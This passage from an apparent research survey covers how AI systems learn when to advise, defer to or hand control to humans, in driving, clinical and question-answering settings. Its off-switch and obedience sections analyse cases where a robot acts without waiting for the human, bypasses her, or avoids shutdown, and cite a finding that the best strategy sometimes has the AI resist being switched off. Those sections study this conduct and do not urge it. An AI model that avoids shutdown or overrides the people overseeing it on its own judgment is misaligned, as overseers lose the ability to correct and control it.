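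Two simulations tested the algorithm, one of a shop ordering stock and the other based on the machine-repair problem from *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. With ψ at 0.7, the algorithm earned more on average than ordinary Q-learning or the default policy. When ψ was below 0.5, it did only slightly better than the default. The proof does not apply to these simulations because it requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, and they used a fixed rate of 0.9.

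The algorithm has no option to defer and no penalty for giving advice, so it learns what to recommend but not when a recommendation is worth the interruption. Faros and colleagues leave two harder cases to future work, one where the default policy is unknown and one where the human sees only part of the state. *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (2024), a later paper on systems that combine people, software and machinery, cites both this algorithm and the work by Chen and colleagues.

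### Learning from records and from real people

A designer can avoid much of the burden of live trials by learning from past data. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri propose using their estimates of the human's behaviour to calculate a range of plausible values for a new advice policy. The designer would deploy the new policy only if the bottom of that range exceeds the estimated value of the current policy by a safety margin.

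Suppose the current policy is worth 11.3 and the margin is 0.1. A new policy with an estimated value between 11.5 and 12.5 would pass, but one with an estimate between 11.2 and 12.8 would not. UCB-AD acts on the most favourable estimate, so it would favour the second policy. The cautious rule protects patients, but it can reject good advice indefinitely if the records contain too few examples of that advice.

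McLaughlin and Sinchaisri also sketch how existing optimistic learners could search only among the policies that advice can bring about. They say regret guarantees would carry over with different constants, but give no proof.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. Their system used a trained AI agent to narrow the available actions, and players had to choose from those that remained. Players with this support did about 30% better than players on their own and over 2% better than the AI agent. This is good evidence that a machine can improve human decisions over many steps. But players could not reject the restriction, so the experiment does not test a rule that depends on learning how likely people are to follow advice.

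*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) uses a learned policy to decide when people see the AI's support, but it studies classification tasks, where one decision does not change the next case. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the AI withholds advice at random. This separates people's reactions to selective advice from the effects of any particular selection rule, but it doesn't test whether a learned rule would choose the right moments.

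The simulations don't show whether UCB-AD or RFE-β could learn a real person's adherence before she lost patience. They also don't test what happens if her adherence changes. Suppose she follows 80% of the first 1,000 suggestions and then, tired of the program's experiments, only 40% of the next 200. UCB-AD gives every suggestion equal weight, so its estimate before the margin would still be 73%.

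## Handing over control completely

An advisory system has to learn how often the clinician accepts its suggestions. A system that acts by itself does not need to, because its actions take effect while it is in control and the clinician's take effect once it hands over. The comparison therefore does not include the acceptance probability ψ. It depends instead on the value of the clinician's time, the penalty for switching, and whether she is available.

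Take a car that can drive itself or pass the wheel to a person. Let π_M be the machine's policy, π_H the driver's, c the cost of her time for one step, and x the cost of a switch in either direction. The value of an action now depends on who will be at the wheel when the next step begins, because that determines whether the next step needs a switch. Write Q(a, human) and Q(a, machine) for the two cases, with all later costs of time and switching included. If the machine is driving, it should hand over when

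Σ π_H(a | s) · Q(a, human) − Σ π_M(a | s) · Q(a, machine) > c + x

If she is already driving, she should keep driving as long as the left-hand side exceeds c − x. If it is between c − x and c + x, whoever has control should keep it.

This example uses invented numbers for a journey of seven stretches. The gain on each stretch is how much better the human does than the machine, minus the cost of her time. The machine starts out driving.

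| Stretch | Gain if she drives | Best driver if switching is free | Best driver if a switch costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | human | machine |
| 2 | −0.2 | machine | machine |
| 3 | 0.4 | human | machine |
| 4 | −0.8 | machine | machine |
| 5 | 0.8 | human | human |
| 6 | −0.2 | machine | human |
| 7 | 0.7 | human | human |

With free switching, the total gain is 2.3, but it takes seven switches. If each switch subtracts 0.5, the seven subtract 3.5, and the journey goes worse than if the machine had driven all the way. The best plan is then to leave the machine in control for four stretches and hand over once, for a net gain of 0.8. The machine would do slightly better than the driver on stretch 6, but giving it the wheel there would take two more switches, losing 1.0 to gain 0.2. If each switch subtracts more than 1.3, the machine should never hand over.

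### Choosing once per task

A designer can avoid switching control mid-task by having the system choose who is in control at the start. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) have a robot choose at the start of each run between a person with a gamepad and one or more automatic controllers, including one that learns from the person's demonstrations and its own attempts. They count a demonstration as 1 unit of human time and rescuing the robot after a failure as 5. They assume that the person always succeeds, so the robot should call the person when its chance of failure exceeds one in five.

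The robot has to estimate its chance of failing, and it subtracts a margin for uncertainty. If the estimate is 30% and the margin is 15 percentage points, it treats the risk as 15% and attempts the task. This gives it experience with tasks it has rarely tried.

In a test where a real robot had to drive through a partly closed door 400 times, this rule used 142 demonstrations. Its total cost was 442, which implies 60 failures. When the robot received all 142 demonstrations first and then worked alone, the total cost was 517, which implies 75 failures. The team ran each method only once, so the difference may be due to chance. In a simulated block-pushing task, averaged over 15 runs, the rule also took less human time than giving all the demonstrations first. In an easier simulated navigation task, giving 130 demonstrations at the start worked about as well as the best version of the rule.

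### Learning when to switch

A program that can switch at every step needs to know how both drivers behave and how the road responds. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, designed an algorithm that learns both while driving. It looks for the switching policy with the lowest expected value of

Σ [ road(s, a) + control(d) + switch(e, d) ]

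where the sum runs over all the steps, s and a are the state and action at each step, d is whoever drives then, and e is whoever drove on the step before. The three terms are the cost of what happens on the road, the cost of having that driver in control, and the cost of switching from the previous one.

Their model, a *two-layer MDP*, splits each step into two layers. In the first, the program picks the next driver based on the road and who drove last, and that driver's policy determines the action. In the second, the road and the action determine the next state. A left turn has the same effect whoever makes it, so the two-layer model uses every left turn to improve the same estimate. A general-purpose learner would merge the layers and learn separately how the road changes when the human drives and when the machine drives.

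For each driver and state, the program records how often the driver chose each action, p̂. It then keeps every set of probabilities p that is close enough to these frequencies:

Σ |p(a | s) − p̂(a | s)| ≤ √( 2 · log(C / δ) / n )

Here n counts how often this driver has been in control in this state, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and C grows with the number of episodes, states and actions. A similar *confidence set* covers the probabilities of what happens on the road after each action. Before every episode, the program finds the switching policy with the lowest cost under the most favourable probabilities in these sets. If it overrates a driver, it gives that driver control and uses the new data to correct the estimate, as does UCB-AD, the advice-learning algorithm that starts by assuming full adherence.

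The sets shrink slowly. The driving test has about 1,875 states and runs for 20,000 episodes. With δ at 0.1, even at the end of the test, the formula rules out nothing about the driver in any state where she has driven fewer than 50 times. To rule out anything about how the road responds to an action, it needs about 700 tries of that action in the same state.

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that, with high probability, total regret over T steps is at most on the order of

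L · |S| · √(|A| · T)

where L is the length of an episode, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions, leaving out constants and logarithms. With four times as much driving, the limit on total regret only doubles, so the average loss per step tends to zero. The corresponding bound for UCRL2, a standard general-purpose learner, has the number of drivers in place of the number of actions. With two drivers and three actions, it is slightly lower.

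The two layers help when several teams use the same roads, because the teams can pool what they learn about the road even though each human has her own habits. For ten teams in this driving task, the bound is less than half the bound for ten separate copies of UCRL2, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The simulations matched this pattern. The road had three lanes, with grass, stones and other cars as obstacles. The machine had trained only on roads without cars, and the simulated human judged the three cells ahead with some random error. The program learned to leave the machine in control in light traffic and switch to the human when traffic grew heavier. The program's regret was about the same as UCRL2's with one team, but clearly lower with ten teams and 5,000 episodes each.

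### Now or one step later

Trying out drivers is harmless in a simulator, but a hospital can't experiment on patients in this way. In 2021, Joshi and colleagues published a method, *Sequential Learning-to-Defer*, that works entirely from past records. It compares two plans. In one, the clinician chooses today's treatment. In the other, the machine chooses it and she can take over tomorrow at the earliest. From the next step on, both plans follow the same mixture of machine and clinician. The machine hands over when

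P( V(machine now) < V(clinician now) − c ) > τ

where c is the cost of calling the clinician and τ is a threshold set by the designer. They suggest a smaller c in critical care than in chronic illness.

The criterion is a probability because the records leave some doubt about how patients respond to treatment. The method uses the records to form a distribution over possible models of the patient, samples models from it, and calculates the share in which handing over now is better by more than c. If that share is 30 out of 100, the machine hands over when τ is 0.2 but keeps control when τ is 0.5. The method also fits a separate model for each time step, since a patient's response can change during treatment.

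As written, the criterion subtracts c for a handover now, but its values don't include c for later handovers, so waiting looks better than it is. Suppose c is 0.4, and handing over now improves the patient's expected outcome by 0.3 and makes a later handover half as likely. The criterion leaves the machine in control, but counting the clinician's time saved later raises the gain to 0.5, so the machine should hand over. The method also has no penalty for switching control, so control can pass back and forth every day.

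Two of the four test environments were also used in the earlier comparison with single-step rules. One is a small artificial task in which the better action reverses partway through, and the other simulates adolescents with diabetes whose bodies gradually change. The remaining two tests used the records of 32,960 people with HIV. In those tests, the "machine" followed a standard first treatment, and the "clinician" followed either guidelines for a second treatment or a different first treatment chosen by doctors who worked with the team.

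| | Artificial task | Diabetes | HIV, second treatment | HIV, different first treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, machine alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Value, clinician's policy alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Value with handovers | 8.0 | 36.9 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| How often the machine hands over | 51% | 40% | 34% | 46% |
| Value with handovers, one sampled model | 8.0 | 36.7 | 9.3 | 6.5 |

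In each test the combination scored higher than either policy alone, though for the second HIV treatment its lead over the clinician's policy is within the margin of error. Drawing a single model and treating it as the truth (last row) made almost no difference in the two simulators but lowered the HIV results sharply, so allowing for uncertainty seems to matter most with complex real records. A version that assumed patients always respond the same way did no better than the clinician's policy in either simulator, because it handed control to the clinician at every step.

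When the machine hands over control, it can also show the clinician where the uncertainty comes from. In one sample run from each simulator, only about 1% of the variance in the outcome came from uncertainty about the model. The rest came from chance variation in the environment, so collecting more records would have reduced the variance very little.

No clinician made decisions in any of these tests. In the diabetes simulator, a learned program with some random choices added stood in for the clinician, and nobody has used the resulting rule to treat HIV patients. The results show that two policies with different weaknesses can do better together, provided the estimates of both are good.

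### Training the machine for the steps it will keep

Both of these methods take the machine's policy as given. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) train that policy together with the rule for handing over control, which they call the *triage policy*.

The two are trained together because the machine that drives best alone may not give the best results when paired with a human driver. Suppose a route is half motorway and half town. The driver handles 95% of situations correctly in town but does worse than either of two machines on the motorway, so the machine drives on the motorway and the driver takes over in town. If the first machine gets 92% right everywhere, the team averages 93.5%. The second machine gets 99% right on the motorway and only 60% in town. It is much worse alone, but the team averages 97% with it.

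Training such a machine is circular, because the steps it should keep depend on how good it is, and how good it becomes depends on which steps it practises. Straitouri and colleagues improve both at once. In each state, the triage policy usually picks whoever has the lower expected cost, and occasionally picks at random to gather data. Training has two stages:

1. The program learns from records of the human driving alone. It reweights them to resemble shared driving. If the human turned left 20% of the time in some state and the machine would do so 60% of the time, each recorded left turn there counts three times. Reweighting can't supply data on actions the human never takes.
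2. The human and the machine drive together, and the machine's policy changes only through the steps it controls. This stage picks up any effect that switching has on the human.

They tested the method on the same kind of three-lane road, with different blind spots in each of three scenarios. In the first, the human overlooked cars and the machine overlooked grass, and the pair did better than either alone. In the second, the human wanted to stay in charge, so each step of machine control carried a penalty. The machine then drove about 25% of the time, compared with about 45% in the first scenario, and took over only to avoid danger. In the third, the human failed to notice cars on the step when control switched.

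For comparison, the team tried a machine trained to drive alone and then left unchanged. It did about as well as the specially trained one in the first two scenarios. The special training helped only when switching impaired the human. In one run, the unchanged machine could not see a stone ahead and handed control to the human, who steered straight towards a car. The specially trained machine kept control at that point. The experiment is therefore better evidence for adapting to the human's lapses than for dividing the work between specialists.

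### The first moments after a handover

A default policy estimated from continuous driving describes a driver who has been watching the road. A driver who takes over after a period of inactivity first has to look up and work out what is happening, and during that time her choices may be worse than the policy predicts. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that switching does not change how the human drives, but acknowledge that this is often untrue of real people.

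Ignoring the driver's weaker performance just after a handover can reverse the decision. Suppose she handles 70% of hazards on the first step after a handover and 95% on later steps, while the machine handles 85%. A designer who knows only the 95% figure will expect to gain ten percentage points by handing over for a single dangerous step, but will lose fifteen. The driver has to keep control for at least three steps before her average exceeds the machine's.

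A fixed switching cost does not solve the problem, because a moment's inattention is nearly harmless on an empty road and may be fatal behind a braking lorry. A better model would add the number of steps since the handover to the state and estimate a separate policy for the first few. This needs records of actual handovers, which the second stage of Straitouri and colleagues' training collects. With such a model, the machine might also hand over early, on an easy stretch, so that the driver has settled in before the hazard.

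None of the studies measured how large this effect is in real people, including how long they take to regain control and how many mistakes they make in the meantime. Straitouri and colleagues chose a lapse of exactly one step for their simulated driver. The slower loss of skill that comes from rarely driving would be an additional effect.

### Learning how much autonomy to allow

Between full control by the machine and full control by the human there are intermediate arrangements. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, consider a robot or vehicle with four levels of autonomy:

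- the human performs the action
- the machine asks for approval first
- the machine acts while the human watches and can override it
- the machine acts with nobody watching

The machine uses approvals, refusals and overrides to learn how the human is likely to respond at each level, and picks the level with the lowest expected cost. Suppose asking for approval has a cost of 2, while supervision has a cost of 0.5, plus 6 whenever the human overrides. Supervision has the lower expected cost if she overrides less than 25% of the time.

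A machine that has always asked for approval has no data on overrides. To get some, it has to try a higher level of autonomy, which may be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore require it to get the human's permission before trying a level that its current limits forbid, a rule they call *gated exploration*.

They define the system's *competence* in a situation as the optimal level of autonomy given how this particular human responds, so competence is a property of the pair. If the human underestimates the system, she will refuse requests that she ought to grant, and its competence will be low however well it works. Its competence will also be low if it can't perceive what her decisions depend on. For example, if a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart, her sensible answers will look random to it.

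They prove that the machine eventually settles on the right level, provided it meets every situation often enough, the human's responses follow a stable pattern, and she is willing to allow each level on the way to the best one. In a simulation, a delivery robot repeated one route across a campus. At first it asked for approval for 46% of its actions and did 42% unsupervised. After 150 deliveries it did 87.5% unsupervised, left the rest to the human and no longer asked for approval. It needed about 275 responses to learn this.

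A simulated car that had to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane reached the right level in almost 90% of states after fewer than 60 responses. A real person might tolerate giving that many responses, unlike playing the hundreds of thousands of games in the tests of UCB-AD. But the human was simulated here too, and Basich and colleagues deliberately left out the process of transferring control.

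### When the experts are busy

These methods all assume that the human is available when needed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) drops that assumption. In its setup, a large language model answers a stream of questions and can send any of them to a queue for a pool of experts. Although the questions are independent, the decisions to pass them on affect one another, because each question in the queue lengthens the wait for later ones.

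The best policy passes a question on when

c_e · (1 − h) > M(b)

Here c_e is the cost of a wrong answer and h is the model's accuracy at its current confidence. M(b) is the cost of adding one more question when b are already waiting. It is the fee for the expert's time plus the expected increase in future costs.

In their main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, an expert's review costs 0.25, each waiting question costs 0.03 per round, and the experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. For the last question of the day, when nobody else will join the queue, their formulas give

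M(b) = 0.25 + 0.03 · ((b + 1) / 0.35 − 1)

| Questions already waiting | Cost of adding one more | Pass it on if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

The penalty for deferring can be even higher earlier in the day, because the extra question also delays those that arrive after it. A fixed penalty, like the c in Sequential Learning-to-Defer, would be too high when the experts are idle and too low when they are overloaded.

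The program also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. It gets feedback on an answer only after it passes the question to an expert and the expert reviews the answer. If a few early reviews make the model look better than it is, the program may stop passing on such questions and never correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. Rigter and colleagues instead use a deliberately high estimate of their robot's ability, because the robot's own attempts reveal whether it can do the task.

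With K confidence levels and T questions, this method's regret is at most on the order of √(K · T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Saketos and colleagues prove that in general no method can do better.

They tested the method with small models from the open-weight Qwen family on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. They measured confidence as the share of 20 answers that agreed. On the mathematics problems, this was a useful guide to accuracy, and a program that relied on it alone did about as well as the basic learning method over 100,000 questions. On the medical questions, it was almost useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time, and the program that relied on agreement had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. Taking the queue into account helped only when the experts were too slow to finish each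 question before the next one arrived.

In this model, the experts are always right and a question does not change while it waits. Because patients' conditions do change, the harm from waiting in a hospital would depend on which patients are in the queue as well as how many.

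## When the human knows something the machine does not

A clinician who rejects a suggestion may have seen something that is not in the chart. Most models of advising and deferring exclude this possibility because they assume the machine has all the relevant information that the human has. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri state that the human in their model has no private information about the task. Their model therefore cannot represent a team in which each member has information the other lacks. To include private knowledge, a designer needs a *partially observable* MDP, in which the machine observes only part of the state.

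### A good decision that looks like a mistake

In the two-day example, if the best care follows on day 2, tablets are worth 12 for a borderline patient and the drip 12.4. The clinician gives tablets 75% of the time, which looks like a mistake if all borderline patients are alike. Suppose, though, that some have fragile veins, which their charts don't show but the clinician notices when she examines them.

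| Patient | Share of patients | Value of tablets | Value of the drip | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile veins | 75% | 13 | 12 | tablets |
| Sound veins | 25% | 9 | 13.6 | drip |
| Average for this chart | | 12 | 12.4 | tablets 75% of the time |

She picks the better treatment every time, and her patients average 13.15. The machine has only the last row to work from. It estimates that her default yields 12.1 and that advising the drip would add 0.15 if she accepts half of all suggestions. The advice actually lowers the average by 0.375, because patients with sound veins get the drip anyway, and half of those with fragile veins now get it too and lose 1 each.

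A randomised trial of the two treatments would not expose the error, because 12 and 12.4 are the correct averages, but her results would. Her patients do better than the machine predicts, and better than they would if everyone got the same treatment. A designer can therefore compare the outcomes people achieve without advice with the value the model gives their default policy. If the outcomes are clearly better, either the model is poor or the people know something it leaves out.

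The harm also depends on when she accepts advice. If she accepted the suggestion only when she had no reason to refuse it, it would change nothing here. Using a single ψ for each chart assumes that her acceptance does not depend on what she found in the examination.

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) describes a system trained on records of past decisions to send each case to a human or an algorithm. One version uses cases where people always chose the same action, since that consistency may be a sign of expertise. This clinician would not benefit, because she appears to treat identical patients differently.

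### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a simpler case, in which the human knows exactly what an action is worth and the machine does not. They wanted to know when an AI system would let people switch it off. A robot has a plan worth U to the human. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

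A perfectly rational human who knows U allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), which is never less than U and never less than 0. The same holds on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without her, so waiting is never worse than acting or stopping. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

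Suppose the plan is worth 4 with probability 80% and −6 with probability 20%. Acting is worth 0.8 · 4 − 0.2 · 6 = 2, and waiting is worth 0.8 · 4 = 3.2. The difference of 1.2 is the expected harm she prevents.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 · (1 − e) · 4 − 0.2 · e · 6 = 3.2 − 4.4e

This falls below 2 once e passes 27%. The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is:

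| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Best value without her | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (switch off) | 2.00 | 40% |
| 80% | 2.00 (act) | 3.20 | 27% |
| 95% | 3.50 (act) | 3.80 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.90 (act) | 3.96 | 1.5% |

A robot that is certain of U should wait only for a human who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

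A fixed error rate is crude, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper instead assumes that the human allows the plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U / k)), where a larger k means more erratic decisions. For the plan that is 80% likely to be good, waiting is no longer worthwhile once k reaches about 4.6. At that level, she blocks about 30% of good plans and allows 21% of bad ones.

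These calculations depend on the accuracy of the robot's own probabilities. If it estimates a 99% chance that its plan is good when the true chance is 80%, it will bypass a human who errs 10% of the time and lose 0.76 on average. Designers can't fix this simply by maximizing the robot's uncertainty, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerated doubt makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful. They find that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

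They also note that even a robot that knows the human's goals perfectly may need an off switch, because she may know a fact about the world that it doesn't. The fragile veins are one such fact.

If the robot also has private information, always waiting for the human's decision may not be best, even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose a plan's value is h + m. Only the human sees h, which is 2 or −2, and only the robot sees m, which is 3, 0 or −3, with all values equally likely. When m is 3, the plan is good whatever h is, but a human who sees −2 and does not know m would block it. The robot should act without asking when m is 3, wait for her decision when m is 0, and switch itself off when m is −3. This averages 1.33, compared with 1 if it always waits.

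*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies such games in general and finds that the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown. If the robot in the example could tell her m, it could always wait at no loss. In the paper's model, more communication never lowers the expected payoff, but adding a limited amount can make the AI defer less.

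### Obeying someone who makes mistakes

In the off-switch game, the human makes one decision. Over many decisions, a robot can learn what she wants and use that knowledge to judge her later orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and may follow it or not. The human knows how much each feature of an outcome matters to her, but sometimes gives the wrong order.

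Suppose a car's owner has a fixed preference for either the fastest route or the cheapest, and her orders match it 80% of the time. If the car has no other information, it should obey her first order. But if four of her first five orders are for the fastest route and her sixth is for the cheapest, the odds are 16 to 1 that she prefers the fastest, so obeying the sixth order would be right only about 6% of the time. Over many orders, a car that always obeys will be right 80% of the time, while one that infers her preference from her orders will approach 100%.

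Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. In the long run, the robot gains most from disobeying people who make many mistakes, though it learns more slowly from them.

The main objection to the proof is that it assumes the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when it doesn't. A robot whose model lacked some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

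They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether some set of preferences could explain each one. If often none could, the robot keeps obeying. With ten possible actions, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when all features were present.

The test would not protect the patients with fragile veins. When there are only two treatments and they differ in any feature, some set of preferences will explain either choice. So the clinician's orders would all pass the test, and the robot would treat her orders for tablets as lapses.

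Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, accept that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe. But they argue that machines are sometimes wrong too, so the human operator should reject some refusals. Someone then has to decide whether the human or the machine is mistaken, and private knowledge makes that hard for an outsider to judge.

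### What an intended action reveals

Besides obeying or overruling the clinician, the machine can treat what she intends to do as evidence about the patient. If she is about to give tablets to a borderline patient, the patient probably has fragile veins, even if nobody has recorded them.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, show that this evidence can be valuable even when the human decides badly. In their simulated example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a drug. The machine sees the patient's hormone level but not the patient's mood or wealth, which affect both the physician's choice and the outcome. The probabilities in the paper's appendix give these chances that the patient is healthy after a visit:

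| Hormone level | Physician decides | Machine ignores her intention | Machine does the opposite of what she intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 55% | 85% |
| High | 15% | 45% | 75% |

A machine that ignores the physician's intention gets the same average result from either treatment, because the drug's benefits to some patients and harms to others cancel out. Her intention separates the two groups. She picks the wrong treatment for both, so the best policy is to reverse her choice. In a simulation where the machines had to learn the task, the one that used her intention scored 79, on a scale where constant good health would score about 100. The one that ignored it scored 50, random treatment scored 49, and the physician scored 19.

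Zhang and Bareinboim show that a machine that observes the human's intended action can always do at least as well as one that does not, since it can ignore the intention. If the human's decisions depend only on things the machine can observe, her intention adds nothing and the machine can decide without her. They also call her input indispensable whenever she has information about hidden causes. That claim is too strong, because the hidden information may be irrelevant to which treatment is better.

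The same idea repairs the calculation for the borderline patient. Write Q(a | s, b) for the average value of treatment a among patients with chart s for whom she intends treatment b. If she intends b, the gain from advising a is

ψ · (Q(a | s, b) − Q(b | s, b))

When she intends tablets, this is 0.5 · (12 − 13) = −0.5, so the machine should stay silent. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri already let her intention affect whether she accepts, and here it also affects what the treatments are worth.

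The records never show what the drip would have done for patients to whom she gave tablets. With two treatments, a designer can work this out by combining her unadvised records with a randomised trial on similar patients. The trial gives an average of 12.4 for the drip. The records give 13.6 for the quarter of patients she chose to put on it, so its value for the rest must be (12.4 − 0.25 · 13.6) / 0.75 = 12. With three or more treatments, this calculation has too many unknowns. In that case, Zhang and Bareinboim use a procedure that records the human's intention before assigning an action at random, which few hospitals would allow outside a trial.

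Asking for her intention also takes up her time, so they consider a machine that may consult her in only a limited share of steps. When it could consult her in 10% of steps, it got about 11% of the benefit of always consulting her, rising to 46% at half of steps and 88% at 90%. The benefit grows almost in proportion because knowing her intention adds 30 percentage points at either hormone level, so no steps are more important to ask about than others. The example is also artificial because the physician is wrong in a perfectly regular way. If she noticed that the machine always reversed her choices and she changed her habits in response, the rule would start to do harm.

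### How private information slows learning

Private information also makes it harder to find out which advice works. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) studies a series of separate decisions. In each round, the machine sees its own information and sends a recommendation. The human sees the recommendation and her own private information, then chooses an action, and both see the reward. Neither side knows which decision rules the other is considering, a condition the paper calls *opacity*.

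Suppose the machine is choosing among N possible advice policies over T rounds, with K actions available to a human who follows one fixed rule. Without private information or opacity, the pair can keep its total regret to at most

√(2 · T · K · log N)

With either one, worst-case regret is at least on the order of √(T · N). Going from a thousand policies to a million raises the first bound by about 40% and the second by a factor of about 32.

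The gap comes from how much the machine can learn from each outcome. If it can predict how the human would respond to any recommendation, it can learn something from one outcome about every policy that would have led her to the same action. Otherwise, it may learn only about the policy it used, and it has to try the policies one by one.

In the worst case, a recommendation can take any form, such as a risk score, a highlighted image or a long explanation. Learning becomes much easier if the human follows a fixed rule and the machine can only name an action or leave the decision to her. Each result then gives information about every policy that would have sent the same message, so regret again grows with the logarithm of N. For one-step decisions, the machine can therefore learn quickly when to advise a clinician with settled habits, even if she has private knowledge.

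If the human is also learning how to interpret the advice, the problem may be hard again. Bordt and von Luxburg conjecture, but do not prove, that it is hard even with two actions and two possible recommendations. They show that when both sides learn, a simple arrangement comes close to the best possible worst-case result. The human tells the machine which of its policies to use and tracks the results. In practice, this resembles building a few candidate systems from past data and testing which works best with real doctors, but it offers no way to search a large set of candidates quickly.

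### Narrowing the choice

A machine can take a middle course between advising and deferring by ruling out some actions and letting the human choose among the rest. The human can then use what she knows without having to explain it. Straitouri and colleagues tested this approach in a 2025 wildfire study.

The system starts with an AI agent's score for each action and rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. It then keeps every action whose score is within ε of the best. If four actions score 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0, the human has essentially no choice when ε is 0, two actions to choose from when it is 0.1, three when it is 0.2, and all four when it is 1. The system also adds a small random amount to every score except the highest, so that average performance changes smoothly with ε. This lets a search algorithm test a few values of ε and concentrate on the promising ones.

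In the game, a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the system fades the tiles that the player may not select. Each of the 1,600 participants played 10 games, with ε varying between games. At the best setting, an ε of about 0.1, players using the system scored about 30% better than unaided players and 2% better than the AI agent. The score drops by one point for each tile that catches fire, so the 30% lead means that roughly 30% fewer tiles burned.

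The lead over the AI agent is small but statistically significant (p = 0.01). It may be somewhat overstated if the team chose the best ε from the same games it used to measure the lead.

Straitouri and colleagues' mathematical model allows the human to have information that the machine lacks, and they give the example of a doctor's conversations with patients. The game doesn't test this, because the agent received the same game state that players could see on the map. Players presumably improved on the agent by correcting some of its errors among actions that it scored almost equally, which is useful but requires no private knowledge.

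If the clinician has private knowledge, the result would depend on whether the right action is still available after the cut. Suppose the borderline patient could also have an injection, worth 8 whatever the state of her veins. On the rescaled scores, the drip gets 1, tablets about 0.91 and the injection 0. With ε at 0.1, the clinician can choose between tablets and the drip, and her patients average 13.15. With ε at 0.05, she is left with only the drip, which she can't refuse as she could if it were advice, and the average drops to 12.4.

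Choosing ε from real outcomes gives some protection, even when the system has no access to what the human sees. If her knowledge matters, larger sets will produce better results and the search will favour them. In principle, the best ε does at least as well on average as either the human or the AI alone, since the search includes both of those cases. But one ε applies to every state, so a value that works well overall can still exclude the right action for a rare patient. A direct test would show players something that the agent cannot see, such as the wind direction, and measure how much that information still improves their results when the system limits their choices.

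## How advice changes the human

Nearly all the models so far treat the clinician's default policy and her response to advice as fixed. A program used on the ward for a year may change both. If it reminds her every morning to keep stable patients on tablets, which she does anyway, she may stop reading its messages. If it always tells her when a patient needs the drip, she may get worse at noticing for herself, or she may learn the signs.

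Either change can make deferring the better choice, even when the advice is correct and giving it carries no penalty. In the two-day example, advising the drip for a worse patient gains 2ψ, or 1 if she accepts half of all suggestions. Reminding her about tablets for a stable patient gains nothing. If the reminders lower ψ to 0.35, each later suggestion for a worse patient gains only 0.7. The single-step formula gives a reminder a value of zero because it omits the reminder's effect on tomorrow's ψ.

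### Engagement that rises and falls

Steyvers and Mayer build this effect into their model. They call the user's willingness to take advice *engagement*. This is the acceptance probability ψ, except that it now changes after each decision. A parameter η sets how fast:

- If the program advised and she would have been right anyway, ψ falls to ψ · (1 − η).
- If the advice prevented an error, or if she made an error with or without advice, ψ rises to ψ + η · (1 − ψ).
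- If the program was silent and she was right, ψ stays the same.

With ψ at 0.8 and η at 0.3, one decision has these effects:

| What happens | Engagement afterwards |
|---|---|
| The program advises and she would have been right anyway | 0.56 |
| The program advises and prevents an error | 0.86 |
| The program advises, she ignores it and makes an error | 0.86 |
| The program is silent and she is right | 0.80 |
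| The program is silent and she makes an error | 0.86 |

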